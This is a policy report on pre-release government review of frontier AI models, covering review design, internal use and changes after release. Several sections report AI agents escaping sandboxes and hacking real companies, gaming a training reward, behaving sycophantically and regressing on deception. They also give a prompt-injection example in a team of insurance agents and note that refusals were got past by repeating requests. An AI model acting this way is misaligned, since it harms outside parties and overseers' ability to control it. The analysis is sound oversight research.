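De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. In her article, she proposes five questions to distinguish a proper review process from one that depends on officials' discretion. The questions are what brings a model under review, how long the review can last, who gets access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. Neither of the June cases has good answers to these questions.

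| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Officials acted on Amazon's report, without a published threshold | A source cited "Mythos-like" capability, without a published threshold |
| Duration | No announced limit; the controls lasted 18 days | No announced limit; the preview lasted 13 days |
| Access | The government approved more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | The government reportedly cleared about 20 customers |
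| Appeal | No known appeal process; Anthropic negotiated and added a filter | No known appeal process; OpenAI negotiated and made unspecified changes |
| Public reporting | Most details come from Anthropic | Most details come from OpenAI and unnamed sources |

De Mooy suggests deciding which models are covered by copying older export rules, which set exact public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. An AI developer could likewise know which abilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions. De Mooy would use the computing power used in training only as a first screen, because later training can make a model much more capable with little additional computing power.

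The proposal would set a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of five results: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons. Under these rules, GPT-5.6's preview would have counted as a limited release, and OpenAI would have known what it had to do to end it.

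If a developer may release a model by default once the review deadline passes, it could answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline. The government could reduce this risk by starting the clock only when it has the model and the information it needs. Without a deadline, officials can hold up a product by doing nothing.

De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to a different authority, and the public to get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would reveal little about hacking techniques, but they would have shown whether the US government reviewed GPT-6 Astra at all.

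The August framework may have answered some of the five questions for companies that have read it. But the public can't check whether it did, and a smaller developer without a copy is in much the same position as Anthropic was in June.

### Choosing the approved organisations

A limited release gives a head start only to defenders who are approved for access. Bove reports that the more than 100 organisations approved for Mythos 5 included companies and federal agencies. Only about 20 were approved for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had not named them when the preview began.

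The government has not published how it chose them. If developers propose names from their customer lists, as the records in the Protect Democracy case suggest, large existing customers have an advantage. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important free software may need help just as much but have nobody to propose them. De Mooy worries that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have enough influence to negotiate access.

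Early access is also worth money because an approved company can repair its systems or build new products while its competitors wait. RUSI suggests that being a trusted partner may help companies win customers and government contracts. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising clients to approach agencies and position themselves for selection soon after the order came out.

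Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the draft Great American AI Act, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one party's national committee and not the other's before an election. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect without published criteria.

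Large developers have advantages in the process too. Altman could speak directly to Lutnick and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and OpenAI could keep experts in Washington for as long as officials had questions. Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. A start-up with 30 employees could hardly match that. If such help becomes a normal part of quick reviews, smaller companies will wait longer or avoid building models that need review.

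In June, though, the burden fell on the two large companies. Smaller developers with less capable models and Chinese developers of open-weight models could release their models freely. The coalition that asked for the framework's publication, more than 25 organisations by Stan's count, argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers. That is plausible in the long term, but the summer's events don't yet show it.

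### The position of allied governments

The letter of 12 June made no distinction between allies and adversaries. Taken literally, its phrase "any foreign national" covered British government testers, even though UK AISI had found one of the most important warning signs about Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The wording made little practical difference at the time because Anthropic shut down the models for everyone. If a company could check nationality in a future case, the same wording could cut off a useful outside tester while Americans continued to use the model.

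European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive for them. The approval of 26 June then covered only US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international Glasswing partners when the controls ended. A British bank using much the same software as an American one would have had to wait longer to search that software for flaws with Mythos 5.

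American officials have reason to be careful about giving other countries early access, because each one adds people who could leak a model or misuse it. But flaws in common software affect all countries, and an attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier may reach its American customers. Agreeing in advance on a list of trusted foreign governments and defenders would address both concerns better than deciding in a hurry.

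RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. In June, a group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A US order can't cut buyers off overnight from a model they have downloaded. The US review also reportedly exempts such models, so a policy meant to control dangerous abilities could increase the use of models that nobody can recall.

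RUSI contrasts the US order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. But developers may be less willing to cooperate with the AI Office because it is also a regulator. The United States quickly got both companies to cooperate, but partly because it had a much blunter power in reserve.

### An agency that defends networks and exploits their flaws

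The NSA, which has a central role in the framework, has a directorate that protects American networks. It also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into other countries' systems, and a software flaw that nobody else knows about is valuable for that work.

The NSA faces a conflict when it gets early access to a model that can find security flaws in software. If the model found a way into an operating system that both American hospitals and a foreign army use, the agency's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw immediately, while its intelligence staff might want to keep it secret. The US government decides such cases through a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but officials can choose secrecy. Keeping flaws secret is risky. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using an NSA hacking tool that had been stolen and published.

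Early access could sharpen the conflict, because one model might find many flaws in a few weeks. Officials don't have to tell the developer what they find, but the order does set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of important systems can share information about flaws and coordinate repairs. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

No published evidence shows that the NSA has used early access under the order to collect flaws for attacks. CAISI ran the publicly known tests in the GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 cases. But CISA, the agency that is supposed to represent defenders, is weak. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, and that the White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million.

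## What risks arise before a model reaches review?

A review under Executive Order 14409 cannot begin until the developer hands over a model, and by then the developer's staff may have used it for months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model involved in its incident.

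### What developers use unreleased models for

When developers give coding and research to unreleased models, the models now often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April 2026 the company was using agents on a scale that ordinary access controls and monitoring were not built for. Anthropic also has its models look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains and tests them.

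The harm an agent could do depends on its permissions. One that only suggests code to a programmer can do little by itself, but one that can change shared infrastructure or open the files containing a model's weights could do a great deal. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, though the automated accounts may have belonged to ordinary programs rather than AI agents. The company now puts its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or behind a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

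Models also act during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so an unfinished model can already do things on the company's computers.

Developers seldom publish when their staff start using a model. Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning in February 2026 and released it to selected partners in April, so the model had been acting on the company's computers for at least about a month before that release.

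### Theft, loss of control and misuse by insiders

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, and that tests shortly before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. An AI agent used internally might sabotage AI research, copy its own parameters to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR compared developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strict precautions long before anyone uses their results. It also objected that companies building models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

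The risk of theft before review is no longer hypothetical. A model's parameters exist as files from the start of training, and a thief who copies them gets the model without the filters on its public version. In early April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, months after the model's training run.

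Loss of control is also no longer only a theoretical risk, as the summer's incidents show. METR now studies models while companies are still using them only internally. In a podcast episode recorded in May 2026, host Rob Wiblin said a tester had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a malicious Claude that wanted to start a rogue AI deployment there. The danger may grow as models do more of the research themselves, and METR found in November that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

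There is less public evidence of misuse by insiders than of the other risks, and none of the summer's incidents involved it. But an employee with access to a model without safeguards could get help that the public version would refuse to give, such as help with an attack.

The main counterargument is that internal use carries much less risk of misuse by strangers, because a company has far fewer employees than customers. It knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can switch a model off. But internal models often run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

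### A gap of 55 days

A developer's staff might use a model for weeks before a review begins. Suppose they start using it on day 5, the government gets it on day 60, and the developer releases it on day 90. The staff will have used the model for 55 days before any outsider sees it, and for 85 days by release if they continue during the review.

Officials' reported preference for nearly finished models would lengthen this gap. Suppose the developer waits until day 75 to have such a version. The model is then in use for 70 days before an outsider sees it, and only 15 days remain before release. If testers need 12 days to find a serious fault, and the developer needs another 14 to retrain the model and check the repair, the later start makes the repair miss the release date:

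| | Review starts on day 60 | Review starts on day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use before the review | 55 days | 70 days |
| Testers report the fault | Day 72 | Day 87 |
| Developer finishes the repair | Day 86 | Day 101 |
| Compared with release on day 90 | 4 days before | 11 days after |

With the later start, the developer has to delay the release, release the model with the fault, or add a quick filter that may not fix it. It could plan a release on day 105 instead, but the model would still be in use for 70 days before the review. Testers could shorten that period by examining an early version and then checking the final one, though they would have to do some work twice. The order allows early contact, because a developer can ask whether a model is covered while still developing it.

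All this assumes that the developer intends to release the model. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release date to count back from and probably no review, though a few laws place duties on companies for internal use.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the summer involved a model of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that drove most of the activity in the incident. In May, while OpenAI was training this and other research models, agents began leaving one another messages in shared company software and also reached the internet. OpenAI had not enabled messaging between agents or internet access in many of these training environments.

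In July, OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability on 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents that were stuck shared what they had found and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, expecting to find solutions there. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but mistakenly believed that the test would also check how they had found those answers.

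Several protections failed together. The sandbox relied on software with unknown flaws, the models were willing to exploit them, and OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or realise how significant the communication was. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

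Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message between agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and later said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which was "never intended for public release".

A pre-release review could hardly have prevented this intrusion. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, agents inside the company gained administrator access to the shared software. CAISI was running extra tests on GPT-5.6 during that preview, but no published account suggests that CAISI had access to the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the intrusion, and a reviewer might have noticed its tendency to go outside its task. But that behaviour would probably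 have been much rarer if the reviewer had tested the model only with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August, when staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other similar or worse cases.

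The security company Irregular, an outside partner, built all four tests. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
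- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library for programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 later reached customers or selected partners, while the fourth model was for internal research.

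A later government review could not have prevented break-ins during the developer's own testing, and a reviewer using the same faulty set-up might have caused more. But the review could have warned future users about Mythos 5. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misbehaviour. When Anthropic recreated the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Testers could spot such a strong tendency in a handful of attempts, but only if they thought of the right scenario. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

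Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Although Anthropic had published quickly and in detail, an official who relied on the July account would have got too favourable an impression of the models.

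### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during testing, which Axios says took place before deployment. A spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta's model had therefore reached the internet by accident, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way out, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation.

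Google's three incidents happened in May, also in pre-deployment tests run by Irregular. A fictional company in the tests had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. Irregular told the AI developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

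Google had informed the three companies but thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google found no damage and did not consider the behaviour to be misalignment. Google may be right, since the model stopped, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models in July and revised it after a closer look.

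Reviewing the finished Meta and Google models would not have prevented these break-ins either, but inspecting Irregular's test environments might have. At least three developers relied on the same supplier, and a source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. A reviewer who examined one company's model at a time could easily have missed a problem that all the developers shared.

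### Weaknesses in cryptography

Unreleased models can also produce dangerous knowledge while working as their developers intend. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said newer NIST standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

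The risk existed before any release. A thief who had copied one of the models, or an employee with bad intentions, might have found the same weaknesses and told nobody. Both companies have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The case is also good evidence for voluntary disclosure. The companies told the US government, consulted it about what to publish and withheld their methods. On 2 December, federal agencies announced the discoveries and called for a faster move to the new standards. The two companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. None of these steps depended on a planned release or a 30-day review.

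The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders have to take this on trust because the companies are not publishing exact discovery dates. The official warnings were also hard to interpret, since the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" while a statement from three agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

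Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July it published two improved attacks on cryptographic methods, which its researchers had found with Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use.

A company also has less reason to hide a weakness in widely used mathematics than a break-in by its own model. The cryptography announcement made both companies look capable and responsible, whereas Google could expect only embarrassment from announcing its incidents. Good disclosure in cases like the cryptography one is therefore weak evidence that companies will be equally open about break-ins by their own models.

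### The case against earlier review

Results from an unfinished model can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. Any outside test of the discarded version would have described a model that Anthropic was no longer developing. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. Later training on repaired tasks could change a model's behaviour again.

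Early testing would still have some value, because faults are often easier to fix at that stage. Anthropic lost three days by going back in February, but if it had found the same problem a week before release, it could have had to choose between a long delay and a flawed product. The objection applies more strongly to treating early results as conclusions about the final model than to looking for problems early.

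Outside access also creates security risks. Every additional organisation that can use a model without safeguards is another possible target for thieves and another place where something can go wrong. Anthropic's four incidents all began in test environments that an outside partner had built. Government testing has also led to incidents. Models took unauthorised actions as a result of UK AISI hacking tests in which they had deliberately been given internet access.

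After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them under new rules that testers should isolate the test environment, state clearly what the model may do, and watch each run so they can stop it. These rules reduce the risk, but following them takes time and skilled staff, which would be a particular burden for a small testing organisation.

Some outside checks do not require sending a model anywhere. METR's tester worked inside Anthropic, and METR's investigation of the four incidents relies on the company's records and interviews with its staff. That investigation's initial agreement runs for eight weeks, almost twice as long as the order's longest review.

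## What changes after a model is released?

A test result applies to a model in one set-up, with particular parameters, instructions, filters, tools and limits on computing per task. All of these can change after release, and so can the people who use the model. Some changes make a model more capable without altering its parameters, and others change its behaviour suddenly and without announcement.

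### Which results survive which changes

How much an earlier test result is still worth depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Does an earlier result still hold? | Who controls the change | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parameters | Not without new tests | The developer | Users, if the developer announces it; testers who keep repeating the same tests |
| New instructions from the developer | Mostly for abilities; often not for behaviour | The developer | Users who get odd answers; anyone, if the developer publishes its instructions |
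| Altered safeguards | Yes for abilities; no for jailbreaks | The developer | Testers and attackers who keep trying; users whose harmless requests fail |
| Added tools | Successes hold, failures may not, and new kinds of harm become possible | The developer, the customer or another software maker | Whoever runs the tools |
| Better surrounding software | Successes hold, failures may not | Anyone who builds on the model | The builder; the developer sees only the requests |
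| More computing per task | Successes hold, failures may not | Whoever pays for it | The payer and the company that runs the model |
| Customer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) | Not for the modified copy, without new tests | The customer, if the developer allows it | The customer; the developer, if it tests modified copies |
| New groups of users | Yes for abilities; no for estimates of how often harm will occur | The developer, though illicit resellers get round its rules | The developer, from its usage records |
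| Integration into products or teams of agents | Only as a rough guide | The company that builds the product | That company and its customers |

Suppose testers found in March that a model could break into one simulated network but not a better defended one. If the developer doesn't change the model's parameters, it can still break into the easier network in June. By then it might also be able to break into the harder one, because a customer may have given it a better tool or ten times as much computing power. Findings about behaviour can go out of date even faster, since a few sentences of new instructions can affect how the model behaves in every conversation.

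A developer that runs a model on its own servers controls the model's parameters, instructions and safeguards, so it could tell a government when it changes them. It has much less control over what customers build with the model, and often can't see it. For example, a customer's requests may show that an agent is repairing software, but not which other systems the agent can reach.

### GPT-4o's flattery

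On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment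 was that together they may have caused the problem.

The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

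Government reviewers testing the GPT-4o update for hacking ability would have had no reason to look for flattery. A broader review might have found it, but only if somebody had thought the update needed one. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, though it concluded afterwards that no launch is really "small". The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

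OpenAI also promised that problems such as deception could block a launch even when user tests looked good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that it kept this promise in at least one case. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model, only a minor update by its number, had "regressed" on deception and on seeking authorisation, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

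### Grok's altered instructions

The behavior of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed after release without any further training. Developers usually put hidden text, called a system prompt, before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, and for several hours Grok made false statements about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users spotted the problem, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

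xAI blamed an unauthorised change and reversed it. The company already had a review process for system prompts, but somebody had circumvented it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Soon after the May incident, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

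No pre-release test of Grok could have predicted what somebody would later write in its system prompt. A duty to report changes would not have helped much either, since xAI apparently did not know about the May change in time. The company promised more internal checks and began publishing its system prompts. Outsiders can now see what the instructions are supposed to be, but a secret change like the one in May would not appear in the published version.

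### More ability without a new model

Customers can often get better results from a model by paying for more computing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for six OpenAI and Anthropic models without changing their parameters. They raised the limit on how many tokens each model could use and let it submit answers repeatedly. When a model had filled much of its context window, it summarised its earlier work and carried on.

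| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
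| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied considerably between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual limits on the two computing tests were already high, which left little room for a large gain. But on HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, so extra computing does not help with every kind of task.

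Using more tokens does seem to help with hacking. In separate data from UK AISI, all ten models that attempted its 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, which is 20 times the limit used for UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of models' hacking ability. Attackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked, an advantage that people asking factual questions often lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when researchers told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback.

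Extra spending may help defenders less than attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised agents' success in hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve their results in a test where they investigated an attack that had already happened. The comparison covers only two tests, and results may differ for other defensive work, such as searching code for flaws.

Improving the software around a model can also improve its results. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports that on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, an 8-billion-parameter model with improved software outperformed a related 32-billion-parameter model with the original software. However, a higher average can hide losses. In some of the experiments, the improved software made a model worse at solving harder problems.

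Models can now do some of this work themselves. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method in which a model attempts a set of tasks, sorts its failures into patterns and proposes small changes to the software around it. Automatic tests then determine which changes are kept, and the cycle repeats. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models can improve such software and finds clear differences between many of them. A newly released model could therefore make an older one more capable than it was when a government reviewed it a year earlier, even though the older model's parameters have not changed.

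Testers can keep their results useful for longer by reporting how the success rate rises with the amount of computing used, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, instead of giving a single score. If a model breaks into a network in 10% of attempts at $100 each and 40% at $1,000, officials can expect a success rate of roughly 40% at $100 when the price of computing falls by nine-tenths, which they could not predict from the 10% score alone.

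### Products and teams of agents

A developer may test a model as a single agent with a few tools, whereas a customer may run it as several agents with access to email, files and payments. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to summarise claims, another to check them against the policy and a third to pay them. A fraudster hides instructions in a claim, and the first agent copies them into its summary. The paying agent never sees the original claim and trusts the summary, so it sends the money. Each agent might have passed a test by itself, because the failure comes from one agent trusting another's output.

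The chance of a lapse also rises with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of overstepping its instructions on a job, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%. One agent's lapse can then spread to the others, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. A developer could test teams of agents before release, but it could not try every combination that customers will build, some of which will include other companies' models.

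Extra tools change how much harm a model's tendencies can do. A model that tends to go beyond its task can do little harm in a chat window, but much more with internet access. The agents that took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's hacking tests had internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* notes that the institute had also disabled some safety filters, so the case does not show how often this would happen in a commercial product.

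The company that builds the product has to provide much of the protection, since it decides what the agents can reach. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to limit agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). These precautions help even if nobody reviewed the model or the developer later changes it.

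Fine-tuning lets customers change the model itself. If it happens on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the training examples and keep its filters running. But the modified copy might not refuse everything the original would, because further training can weaken behavior learned earlier. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records would need to test its copy, and the government would probably never learn that the copy existed.

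### Can a government review every update?

If a developer makes twelve updates a year and each one gets a 30-day review, the reviews take 360 days when done one after another. The developer could work on the next update during each review, but customers would get every improvement and fix a month late.

The number of reviews under way at any time is, on average:

*reviews under way* = *updates per year* × *days per review* ÷ 365

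If every update required a 30-day review, a developer that updated its model monthly would have about one review under way at any time, and one that updated weekly would have about four. Five developers with monthly updates would have about five reviews under way at once and would need 60 a year. By comparison, UK AISI has studied more than 30 systems in about two years.

Twelve updates a year is plausible. McFadyen and colleagues list seven OpenAI models released between April 2025 and March 2026. At 30 days each, reviewing these models would have taken a total of 210 days. The list includes only models they had test results for and leaves out changes to instructions, filters and tools.

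Reviewing every change would also delay repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours of recognising the flattery, and a 30-day wait would have left hundreds of millions of people with the faulty version. A review rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, but those fixes can have side effects. For example, the filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked.

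A government that reviews only some updates needs a rule for which changes matter, and the simple rules all have gaps. If only models with new names counted, the GPT-4o update would not have been reviewed. If only new parameters counted, the rule would miss changes to system prompts, better software and added tools. Developers could choose which changes to submit, but they can misjudge them, as OpenAI did with its own update. A short set of standard tests after each change could show which changes need a closer look, though OpenAI's standard tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

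The US framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it has a rule for when changes to a released model need review. A developer could therefore follow the framework at launch and then change the model every month, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those changes should have been reviewed.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran on the company's own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the parameters can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities.

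A downloaded open-weight model does not change unless its owner changes it, so a customer can be sure of running the version that a tester examined. Open-weight models also let customers keep their data private, and researchers use them for safety work that requires access to the parameters. But a tester's result applies only to the original file, and other people may be circulating modified copies.

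UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on.

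This gap gives defenders some time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Access to a closed model 30 days before release could add a month. It is uncertain how long the gap will last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and a later test by UK AISI and CAISI suggests that open models did not immediately match them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

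The safeguards on these models did little to hinder the testers. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step, but the attacker could use them to search many targets for an easy way in.

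Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so finding a fault before release is more useful than finding it afterwards. Yet the US framework reportedly exempts these models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. A voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, but that does not explain why the framework leaves out American developers of open models, some of whom might have volunteered.

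Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a related argument that restricting closed models achieves less as open ones improve. It points to Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Opus 4.5. In an independent evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The argument is therefore fairly strong for ordinary attacks. In the summer of 2026, however, closed models still had a clear lead in the most advanced hacking, which the order's benchmark is meant to measure.

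### Attacks with cheap models and resold access

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its findings. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack with little human help. Security professionals originally built such software to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a model without its developer's permission.

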